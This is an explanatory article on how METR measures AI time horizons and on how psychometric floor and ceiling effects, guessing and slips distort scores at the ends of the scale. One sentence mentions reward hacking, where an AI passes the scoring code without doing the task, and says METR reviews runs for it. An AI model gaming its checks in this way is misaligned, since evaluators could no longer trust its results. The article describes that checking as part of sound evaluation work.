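# Floor effects and scale validity at the extremes of AI task-duration metrics

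## How a time horizon is measured

The time horizon measures what AI systems can do in units of human working time. Roughly speaking, an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since applied it to many language models. Its chart of horizons against release dates soon became widely known, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recall in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the decades-long trend of regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

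Time horizons now cover a very wide range. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method, put the horizon of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at two seconds. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. A forty-hour week is 72,000 times as long as two seconds, or about sixteen doublings. A two-second task is a single choice or a single word of code, while a week-long task is a project with many dependent steps, and it is far from obvious that success at both reflects the same ability. Whether one scale can measure both AIs depends a good deal on how METR constructs it.

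### The tasks and their human times

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. The researchers wrote the rest, a collection called SWAA (short for "software atomic actions"), to measure AIs too weak for the other two.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time | Example |
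|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Write a fast custom program for a graphics processor |

The three sets cover the range of task durations unevenly. Most SWAA tasks take between two and fifteen seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so METR has few tasks in between. All RE-Bench tasks have the same duration. Together, the three sets form the first suite, TH1. In January 2026 METR replaced it with a larger suite, TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

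METR measures a task's length by timing professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AIs. It calls each timed attempt a baseline. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful baselines, so successes of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, rather than the two and a half hours that an ordinary average would give. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times for a single task are spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted AI success better than the ordinary mean did.

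The first paper drew on more than 800 baselines, which took a total of 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out of the calculation. They explain that their pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on, so many failures reflected the scheme more than the task. They acknowledge that counting only successes makes human times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

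METR relied on an expert's estimate for tasks that had no usable baseline. There were 21 of these in TH1, and Nguyen and Fithian report that they make up 29% of tasks in TH1.1. For the RE-Bench tasks, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so the human time is eight hours by definition and the score they reached is the standard for success.

The human time a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. METR's baseliners have relevant expertise but have never seen the project before. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and METR's own maintainers took to resolve some real issues in METR's code. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AIs' success on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which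 is some reason to measure task length by newcomers' times. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

### Fitting the success curve

Next, each AI attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later settled on six. Software called a scaffold lets the AI run commands and see their results, and the AI works alone until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Code scores the answer. If the score is a matter of degree, a threshold turns it into a success or a failure. The threshold for HCAST is the score the human baseliners were aiming for, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the scoring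 code without doing the task.

The time an AI takes to complete a task does not affect its measured time horizon. METR notes that AIs usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works autonomously for two hours.

The outcome so far is a table of successes and failures with a human time attached to every row. To this METR fits a success curve, which gives the AI's chance of success as a function of human time. The curve has the logistic form, an S-shape that starts near 1 for very short tasks and falls towards 0 for very long ones:

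p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For each AI, the fit finds the 50% time horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The slope governs how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from one day to two. Similar tasks form families, and each task in a family of n has weight 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate the fit.

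Nothing obliges anyone to read the curve at 50%. Nguyen and Fithian define the q-horizon in general as the human time at which the success curve passes through probability q, which makes sense for any curve that falls steadily. For the logistic curve there is an exact expression. Setting p equal to q and rearranging gives q/(1 − q) = (h/t)^β, and solving for t gives

q-horizon = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

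Suppose an AI has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For q = 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.099 × 12 hours, or about 71 minutes. The 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. This AI should succeed at 98% of one-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks, half of twelve-hour tasks and a third of forty-hour tasks.

The slope matters as much as the horizon here. With β = 1 and the same twelve hours, the 80% horizon would be three hours instead of 71 minutes. For the AIs in the first paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which by the same formula implies slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. So the AI in the example has a flatter curve than those did. (Nguyen and Fithian write the curve with logarithms to base 2, and a slope of 0.6 here is 0.42 in their units.)

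In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The reported horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and the data may constrain it only loosely.

The time horizon is also an average over unlike tasks. An AI's 50% success rate at its horizon combines tasks it reliably solves, tasks it reliably fails, and tasks on which its results vary. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When Kwa and colleagues ran the same calculation on their human baseliners, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, the human "horizon" was around an hour and a half. They regard that figure as artificially low because the baseliners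 had an incentive to give up, but it is still a reason not to equate an eight-hour horizon with what a person does in eight hours.

The logistic curve comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. A raw test score depends on both the test taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separates the two by estimating them together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so nobody has to supply the difficulties in advance. In a common version, a person of ability η answers an item of difficulty α correctly with probability σ(b(η − α)), where b measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. An item is estimated to be hard when few people answer it correctly and those few tend to do well on other items.

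METR departs from this mainly by using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the AIs' results. Ability is then log h, in units of time. METR also assigns a slope to each AI rather than to each item. Kwa and colleagues list several advantages, including that an AI's horizon does not depend on which other AIs METR has tested, and that no second step is needed to turn an abstract ability score into something a reader can picture. Nguyen and Fithian point to a precedent in the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to an outside scale.

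The method requires human time to be a good stand-in for AI difficulty, meaning how hard a task is for AIs as judged from their results, and on the whole it is a fair one. METR's announcement of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes human time as a strong predictor of success, and in the paper the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. The same tasks also tend to be hard for different AIs, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between their results. Without some such consistency, a single scale would make little sense. Yet Kwa and colleagues also found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AIs. If the relation between human time and AI difficulty bent somewhere along the range, METR's formula would have no term for the bend, which would instead affect the estimates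 of h and β.

### Release dates and the doubling time

The chart that made the measure famous needs a second fit. Kwa and colleagues take the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon and draw a straight line through these values against release date:

log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b. Release dates are used only at this stage, not in fitting the success curves. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, the growth on the chart therefore comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the first fit.

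The headline result in March 2025 was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. In November 2026, METR introduced TH2, a suite with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal gives the doubling time at that point as about 3.6 months.

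Kwa and colleagues estimated their confidence interval by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times on resampled data, drawing task families at random, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks. They found that the errors in different AIs' horizons are correlated. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every AI's measured horizon will be too long by a similar factor. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single AI.

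The two fits can therefore be wrong independently of each other. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

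An error in the doubling time affects a forecast much more than an error in the horizon does. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to an AI with a horizon of one working month (167 hours). If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. But an error in the horizon matters more to someone who wants to know whether a given AI can do a day's work unaided, because a factor of two could change the answer.

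The second fit can mislead even when every horizon is accurate, because its result depends on which AIs researchers choose to include. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a date of around mid-2029 for an AI with a one-month horizon. Using only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave 2027 or even late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven leading AIs.

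The two fits can't be treated separately when an error affects only one end of the range. Weak AIs get their horizons mainly from short tasks and strong AIs from long ones. If only the short tasks have the wrong human times, the early points on the chart move while the late ones stay, which changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues believe they saw this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with annotators' time estimates. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AIs of 2024. Comparing the estimates with actual contractors' times showed that the annotators had underestimated the easiest bugs most. That would make the weaker AIs look weaker than they were, and progress look faster.

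METR's own suite may be biased in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler asks whether the harder tasks went to stronger baseliners, but the public data are not enough to tell. If they did, the human times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, the horizons of the strongest AIs are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the chart shows.

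## What floor and ceiling effects do to a test score

Measurements at the ends of the range can mislead if the human times are wrong. They can also mislead when every human time is exact, if there are too few tasks of suitable difficulty. Psychometricians call the results of this shortage floor and ceiling effects. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that the weaker test takers all score at or near the bottom, even if their abilities differ. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that the stronger ones all score at or near the top.

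Scores bunch at the end of a scale because they have stopped responding to changes in ability, as Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) explain in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*. In their formal account, x is a score as a fraction of the maximum, and f is a function that stretches the range from 0 to 1 onto a scale with no upper limit, on which gains add up. A gain of size g then changes the score from x to f⁻¹(f(x) + g). There is a ceiling effect if the difference between this new score and x approaches 0 as x approaches 1. If f is the log odds, for example, a gain that lifts a score of 50% to 73% lifts a score of 95% only to 98%, and a score of 99% to 99.6%.

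A zero is a floor effect when a test is too hard and the zero replaces a lower value that the test could not register. A zero can also occur because the scale has a natural minimum or because the trait is absent. Speed cannot fall below zero, but Šimkovic and Träuble point out that zero speed is not a floor in their sense, because any speed added to it counts in full. The speed of light is a ceiling, because adding to it changes nothing. For an absent trait, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, give the example of alcohol use, where zero is a valid measurement for a person who drank nothing and a more sensitive questionnaire would not change it.

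Time horizons have no lowest value, since the logarithm of a duration can fall without limit, but the shortest tasks in METR's suite take about one second. An AI that failed every task might have a horizon of a tenth of a second, or it might lack the tested ability altogether, and its results would be the same in either case.

### The 15% criterion

A common rule in health research is that a questionnaire has a floor or ceiling effect when more than 15% of respondents get the lowest or highest possible score. *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, a systematic review, takes the rule from *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), by Terwee and colleagues. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of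 older Japanese patients with spinal fractures.

The 15% threshold is a convention, and some studies use others. *The Swedish RAND-36*, an evaluation of a general health survey, applies 15% to whole scales but 50% to single questions. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire treats anything below 30% as acceptable.

Exceeding the threshold for a floor or ceiling effect is also a poor guide to how much the results are distorted. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to science, about 27% of participants gave the highest possible answer to one question. A statistical model that allows for the ceiling nevertheless produced the same estimate of the experiment's effect as an ordinary regression, 0.02 standard deviations. Almost the same share of each group gave the highest answer, so the ceiling could hide very little difference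 between them.

The share of scores at the extreme also depends on who takes the test. Wang and colleagues analysed a memory test in which people heard the same twelve words four times and recalled as many as they could after each hearing. By the third trial, 36% of adults under 40 recalled all twelve, compared with 7% of those aged 60 or more. By the 15% rule, the test had a ceiling effect in the younger group but not in the older one.

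The rule fits AIs poorly. The sixteen that Kwa and colleagues tested are not a sample from any population, and a test can measure an AI badly even if the AI passes some tasks and fails others. It is more useful to ask how precisely a test measures ability at each level.

### How much information a task gives

Psychometrics has a standard answer to that question. The information a test gives about an ability is one divided by the variance of the ability estimate, so more information means a tighter estimate. For a single task on the logistic curve, with slope β and chance of success p, it is

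I = β²p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of one pass-or-fail result. It is largest when p is one half and close to zero when success or failure is almost certain. The slope matters because a steep curve turns a small difference in ability into a large difference in the chance of success. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* works through an item with a slope of 1.5. The item gives 0.56 units of information about a person whose ability matches its difficulty. This falls to 0.34 for a person one unit of ability away, 0.11 at two units and 0.02 at three.

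The same calculation applies to the AI from the earlier example, which has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Information from separate attempts adds up, and the standard error of log h is one divided by the square root of the total. The last column below shows roughly how precisely a hundred attempts at tasks of a single length would estimate the horizon, assuming a known slope and independent attempts.

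| Task length | Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Information per attempt | 95% interval from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 0.019 | 0.007 | 1.1 to 132 hours |
| 1 hour | 82% | 0.150 | 0.054 | 5.2 to 28 hours |
| 16 hours | 46% | 0.248 | 0.089 | 6.2 to 23 hours |

For an AI with a twelve-hour horizon, one attempt at a sixteen-hour task gives about as much information as thirteen attempts at one-minute tasks. One-hour tasks are still surprisingly informative, because the slope of 0.6 is shallow and information falls off slowly. The formula is symmetrical, so an AI with a one-minute horizon and the same slope would yield as little information on a twelve-hour task as the twelve-hour AI does on a one-minute task. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to avoid this floor effect.

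METR also has to estimate the slope. An attempt's information about the slope is (log h − log t)²p(1 − p), where the squared factor grows with the distance between the task and the horizon. For the same AI, this information is 0.80 for a one-minute task, 0.93 for a one-hour task and 0.02 for a sixteen-hour task. Short tasks on their own therefore provide little information about where a twelve-hour horizon lies, but they provide much more about the slope, and a change in the slope can move the point at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

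The formula also shows that a ceiling affects a fitted time horizon differently from a raw score, which can't go above the maximum. The horizon can keep rising past the longest task, but its confidence interval widens, usually more above the estimate than below it. In Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower bound is the estimate divided by 2.3.

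### When every attempt fails, or none does

At the extreme, the estimate disappears. The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose an AI fails all its tasks. The probability of that record is the product, over the tasks, of

1/(1 + (h/t)^β)

Each of these factors increases as h decreases, so their product rises towards 1 as h approaches zero and never reaches a peak.

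An AI with a ten-second horizon, again with a slope of 0.6, would fail all of ten independent attempts at one-minute tasks about 5% of the time. With a horizon of one second, the probability is 44%, and with a tenth of a second it is 81%. Ten failures are therefore good evidence against a horizon much above ten seconds, but because the probability keeps rising as the horizon shrinks, they don't support any particular value below that. A perfect record has the reverse problem, and its estimate is plus infinity. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* says that computer programs remove people with such records from the analysis and print a symbol, such as a row of asterisks, in place of their ability.

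In school testing, few students get every question wrong or every question right. In the data Briggs uses in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, a set of course notes, one of 1,500 students got all 31 mathematics questions wrong and two got them all right. The standard way to get a finite ability estimate for such students is to add a prior, an assumption about how ability is distributed before anyone sees the answers. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives a curve that peaks at a finite value.

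The drawback is that the prior pulls estimates towards the average. In Briggs's data, the standard deviation of the students' estimated abilities, leaving out the infinite ones, falls from 1.16 to 0.92. For an all-fail record, the prior determines how far below the easiest item the estimate lands. Regularisation, a penalty on extreme values in a fit, works in much the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that their trend was not sensitive to it, though the estimate for the weakest AI may still be.

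Still, extreme scores are worth keeping. In a large urban school district, students who scored at the floor in one year also scored, on average, at or near the bottom in other years (Resch and Isenberg, 2014, *How Do Test Scores at the Floor and Ceiling Affect Value-Added Estimates?*). Their floor scores were evidence of low ability, but could not show how low it was.

### Guessing and slips

Everything so far assumes that success becomes almost certain on easy enough tasks and almost impossible on hard enough ones. Neither is always true. People guess, and they make careless mistakes. IRT allows for this with two more parameters:

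p = c + (d − c)σ(b(η − α))

As before, η is the person's ability, α the item's difficulty and b its slope. The lower asymptote c is the success rate of someone with no relevant ability, and the upper asymptote d is the success rate of someone with unlimited ability. Setting c to 0 and d to 1 gives the two-parameter version. The three-parameter version lets c vary, and the four-parameter version lets both c and d vary.

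Guessing reduces the information a test item provides, most of all about weak test takers. A blind guess at METR's four-option shell-script question is right a quarter of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) derives the size of the loss. For a test taker whose ability matches the item's difficulty, an item with lower asymptote c keeps a fraction (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would provide without guessing, which is 60% when c is 0.25 and a third when c is 0.5. More generally, the fraction is 1 − c/p, where p is the test taker's probability of answering correctly. It goes to zero for people far below the item's level, because someone with no skill and someone with a little succeed at almost the same rate.

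Guessing can also cause the 15% rule to miss a floor effect. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* has an example of five items whose lower asymptotes add up to 1.2. Weak test takers get about 1.2 items right on average, so their scores cluster around 1.2 instead of zero, and fewer of them get the lowest possible score.

Slips matter in the opposite situation, when a strong test taker meets an easy item. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, introduced the fourth parameter but found that it improved the fit in only two of four data sets and left students' ability estimates mostly unchanged. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021), research on the parameter then stagnated for about 25 years.

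Jian and colleagues show why it can still matter for an individual. They consider a person who gets the five easiest items right on a ten-item test and the rest wrong, and then change one answer.

| Record | Two-parameter estimate | Three-parameter (c = 0.2) | Four-parameter (c = 0.2, d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five easiest items right | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| The same, and the hardest item right | 0.76 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
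| The same as the first, but the easiest item wrong | −0.76 | −1.64 | −0.19 |

One slip on the easiest item lowers the ability estimate by 0.82 units under the two-parameter version and by 0.06 under the four-parameter version. The drop is largest under the three-parameter version, at 1.42 units, because that version treats successes as partly luck but does not allow for an able person's mistake.

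This is consistent with Barton and Lord, because if few students slip on very easy items, a correction will hardly change the results of a large group, however much it changes the results of those few. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that early mistakes in computerised tests could lead to considerable underestimates of able students' ability, even when the test had 45 items. More recently, *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision for the 4-parameter normal ogive model* described the upper asymptote as particularly valuable in low-stakes tests, where good students make mistakes because they are unmotivated.

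METR's success curve has neither asymptote. For the AI with the 12-hour horizon, a pass on a one-minute task is expected and barely affects the fit. But with the slope held fixed, a failure on that task has a pull of βp, or 0.59, on the estimate of log h, compared with 0.30 for a failure on a twelve-hour task. One-minute tasks therefore give little information on average, but an occasional unexpected failure on one can have a large effect on the estimate. Since each AI is a single point on METR's chart, each AI's estimate matters more than one student's score does in a study of thousands.

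### What happens to estimates of growth

Ceilings do more harm when the aim is to measure change, because people reach them as they improve. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 people taking a test on five occasions and repeated the simulation 500 times. The average true score rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5. They then capped the scores at 15, 14 or 13 and fitted growth curves as if there were no cap.

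| Share at the ceiling on the last occasion | Estimated gain (true value 5.00) | Runs that correctly chose a straight line over a curve |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 18% | 4.75 | 34.2% |
| 29% | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 43% | 4.16 | 0% |

A ceiling distorts the estimated shape of growth sooner than the estimated amount. With 18% of people at the ceiling, the estimated gain was only 5% too small, but the statistical test already selected a curve over a straight line in about two thirds of the runs, because the ceiling made steady progress appear to level off. At the lowest ceiling, there was also a correlation of −0.60 between people's starting levels and their gains, although the true correlation was zero. A floor would instead hide gains at the start, making steady progress seem to accelerate.

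In the memory test, ignoring the ceiling even changed the order of the groups. In an ordinary growth analysis, the youngest adults seemed to learn the least over the four trials, gaining 3.57 words against 3.81 for the oldest, because so many of them had recalled every word and could not score higher. After correction for the ceiling, the youngest gained 4.30 words and the oldest 3.96.

The size of the bias seems to depend largely on what is being estimated. Koedel and Betts, in *Value-Added to What?*, found that ceilings of widely varying severity made a negligible difference to estimates of how much individual teachers add to their students' test scores. The estimates changed significantly only when the ceilings came close to those of minimum-competency tests, which most students pass easily. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data*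 reports simulations of simple before-and-after comparisons in which even mild ceilings caused bias. In one condition, with 50 people, the estimated change was 14% too small with 10% of scores at the ceiling, and 38% too small with 30%. So no single percentage of scores at the ceiling is safe for every purpose.

These results apply only partly to time horizons. They concern scores that cannot go past a limit, whereas a horizon near the end of METR's range mostly becomes uncertain. The bias still occurs if an analyst knows only that a horizon exceeds the length of the longest tasks but records it as equal to that length.

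### Remedies

The correction that Wang and colleagues used is the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. It treats a score at the ceiling as a censored observation, meaning that the true value is known only to be at least that high. Call the ceiling k, and suppose that true scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. A score below k enters the likelihood in the usual way. A score at k enters as the probability that the true score is k or more:

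1 − Φ((k − μ)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simulation, this recovered the true gain of 5.00 at all three ceilings, and the standard error grew only from 0.14 to 0.16. Dropping the people who hit the ceiling did not work, and neither did treating their capped scores as missing, because both methods ignore the fact that these scores were high.

The Tobit model assumes a shape for the distribution of true scores beyond the test's floor or ceiling. Wang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the true scores are distributed differently, and the analyst must also know where the ceiling is. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of patients before and after joint surgery, found that simple Tobit models gave biased results when the groups started at different levels, but a multilevel version with three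 measurements per patient did not.

Statistical corrections cannot recover information that the test did not collect, so the more basic remedy is to add items. According to *The Swedish Version of the Electronic Health Literacy Scale*, a floor or ceiling effect suggests that the scale lacks items at that end. METR has added items at both ends, with SWAA and TH2. After items are added, scores from the old and new versions are comparable only if something, such as a set of shared tasks, links the two scales.

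Adaptive testing makes better use of existing items. Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* explains that a computer can build a separate test for each person because IRT accounts for item difficulty when calculating the score. The computer usually picks each new item to be informative at the person's current estimated ability. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), this method gave a typical error of 0.057, compared with 0.078 with randomly chosen items.

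An adaptive version of METR's test would skip most of the short tasks for a strong AI. That would save a lot of computing, but tasks near the horizon give almost no information about the slope, which the 80% horizon depends on. Adaptive testing also needs a stock of items at every level of difficulty. Even when a computer chooses the items, some schoolchildren get every item right or every item wrong, and *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) compares ways of scoring them.

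## Tasks that take people seconds

METR's first measurements ran into a floor effect. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues tested nine AIs from 2023 and 2024 on only HCAST and RE-Bench, where the shortest tasks take about a minute. Two years of releases were too few to establish a trend. The horizon doubled about every six months when two later AIs were added, but about every three months when only the 2024 AIs were included. A METR researcher describes an earlier attempt in a comment on the critique *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. That chart covered AIs released within six months of each other, and extending its trend by one year gave a 95% interval for the horizon from 30 minutes to two years. Including older AIs would have made the trend more reliable, but they failed almost every task, so METR wrote SWAA to include some they could pass.

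### What SWAA contains

The 66 SWAA tasks are single steps that programmers take many times a day. Three of the five task families are multiple choice, where the AI picks the file that has some property, the team that should look into an alert, or the right response to a request. In one question, the AI picks which of four files probably contains a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. The other two need a typed answer, either a missing word of code or the result of simple arithmetic.

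Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 tasks before seeing how any AI did on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. They developed the prompt, which includes a few worked examples, on a separate set of tasks. The tasks are fairly rough. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote many of them, according to the METR researcher's comment. In a list of the method's limitations that METR published in January 2026, Kwa considers SWAA lower in quality than GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems.

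METR could not time these tasks with its standard setup, because that setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to every attempt. Instead, its own staff did the tasks in a web app built for the purpose. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and allowed only one choice per attempt, so that nobody could succeed by clicking through the options. It timed each typed task three times and let people keep trying until they got it right or gave up.

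### How the oldest AIs scored

| AI | Released | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | Not run, filled in as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 98% | 23% |

GPT-2 can't process enough text at once to work in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues never ran it on HCAST or RE-Bench. They entered a zero for each of those tasks because GPT-3, which is far more capable, scored zero on all of them. Removing these zeros has a negligible effect on their results. This is to be expected, because an AI with a two-second horizon and a slope of 1 would have only a 3% chance of passing a one-minute task, and such a likely failure barely changes the fit.

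METR tested close substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the longer tasks because OpenAI no longer offered the original versions. The substitutes were davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent. METR plotted their results at the originals' release dates.

Kwa and colleagues estimate GPT-2's horizon at two seconds. They plot the horizons of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without giving figures in the text, but the success rates show roughly where they must lie. GPT-3 passed about two thirds of SWAA and nothing longer, so its horizon should be a little above the length of a typical SWAA task. GPT-3.5 passed nearly all of SWAA and almost none of HCAST, so its horizon lies somewhere in the gap between the two sets. That gap, from fifteen seconds to four minutes, spans four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the average rate since 2019. There are hardly any results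 at these lengths, so the estimate for GPT-3.5 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve.

SWAA also has a low ceiling. GPT-3.5 matched the 95% success rate of METR's own staff, and every later AI with a SWAA score in the paper got between 97% and 100%. In practice, the set can only be used to distinguish three AIs.

These models' horizons come from TH1. METR does not explain on its results page why it did not rerun them for TH1.1, but rerunning them would probably have taught it little. Both TH1 and TH1.1 have 66 SWAA tasks. The suite grew because HCAST expanded from 97 tasks to 157, and GPT-3 had not passed any HCAST tasks.

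### Reading time in a two-second task

A person who takes two seconds to answer a question does not spend all of that time deciding. Some of it goes on reading and some on clicking or typing. Psychologists call this part of a response time the non-decision time, and a common way to treat it is as a separate term:

T = t₀ + d

Here T is the measured time, t₀ is the non-decision time and d is the time the decision takes. Kwa and colleagues do not separate the two for SWAA, but one of their examples suggests that t₀ is a large part of the total. The question about which file is a shell script has about ten words, counting the four file names, and adults read roughly four words a second. Reading would then take two and a half of the three seconds that METR gives as the task's human time. (People may be quicker if they stop at the first option, which is the correct one.)

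If reading time, t₀, adds one second to every task, no task can have a measured human time below one second. Differences between short tasks also shrink. Decisions that take half a second and one second have measured times of 1.5 and 2 seconds, which are only 0.4 of a doubling apart instead of a full doubling. Subtracting the extra second from every task would halve GPT-2's horizon to about one second but hardly change GPT-4's horizon of several minutes. So if reading time biases the chart, it makes GPT-2 look too capable and progress since then look too slow.

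Reading time also adds noise, because a long question takes people longer without necessarily being harder for an AI.

The problem continues above one minute. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. HCAST's times include reading the general instructions and SWAA's don't, so times in the two sets are not quite comparable.

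### Guessing

Kwa and colleagues say that leaving guessing out of the success curve affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the paper's results.

GPT-2 scored 40%, which is better than chance. Guessing would average only 25% even if all 66 tasks had four options. But luck could still account for much of GPT-2's score, because a model that could solve one task in five and guessed on the rest would also average 40%. On the same assumption, GPT-3 could solve just over half of the tasks and GPT-3.5 could solve 93%. These estimates assume the worst case, because some tasks require typed answers, which are hard to guess.

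The effect on the horizon follows from the three-parameter curve with a lower asymptote of 0.25. When the overall success rate is 50%, the logistic part of that curve is at one third:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5

If the odds in the logistic part are one to two, the task is 2^(1/β) times as long as the AI's corrected horizon. GPT-2's two-second horizon would fall to one second if its slope were 1, and to about 0.6 seconds if its slope were 0.6. The shortest SWAA tasks take about a second, so METR would have few or no tasks short enough to check the corrected figure.

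Reading time and guessing both inflate the estimate of GPT-2's horizon, but the corrections are small compared with the chart's range. Kwa argues that the trend would be much the same whether that horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### The step at one minute

Kwa and colleagues say that the logistic curve fits fairly well, except for a jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST tasks. The average success rates on the two sets are not enough to show that jump. GPT-4 averages 98% on SWAA and 23% on HCAST, but Nguyen and Fithian put its horizon at four minutes, and a smooth curve with that horizon and a slope of 1 also gives 98% for a five-second task. A low average on HCAST is also expected, because most of its tasks are longer than four minutes.

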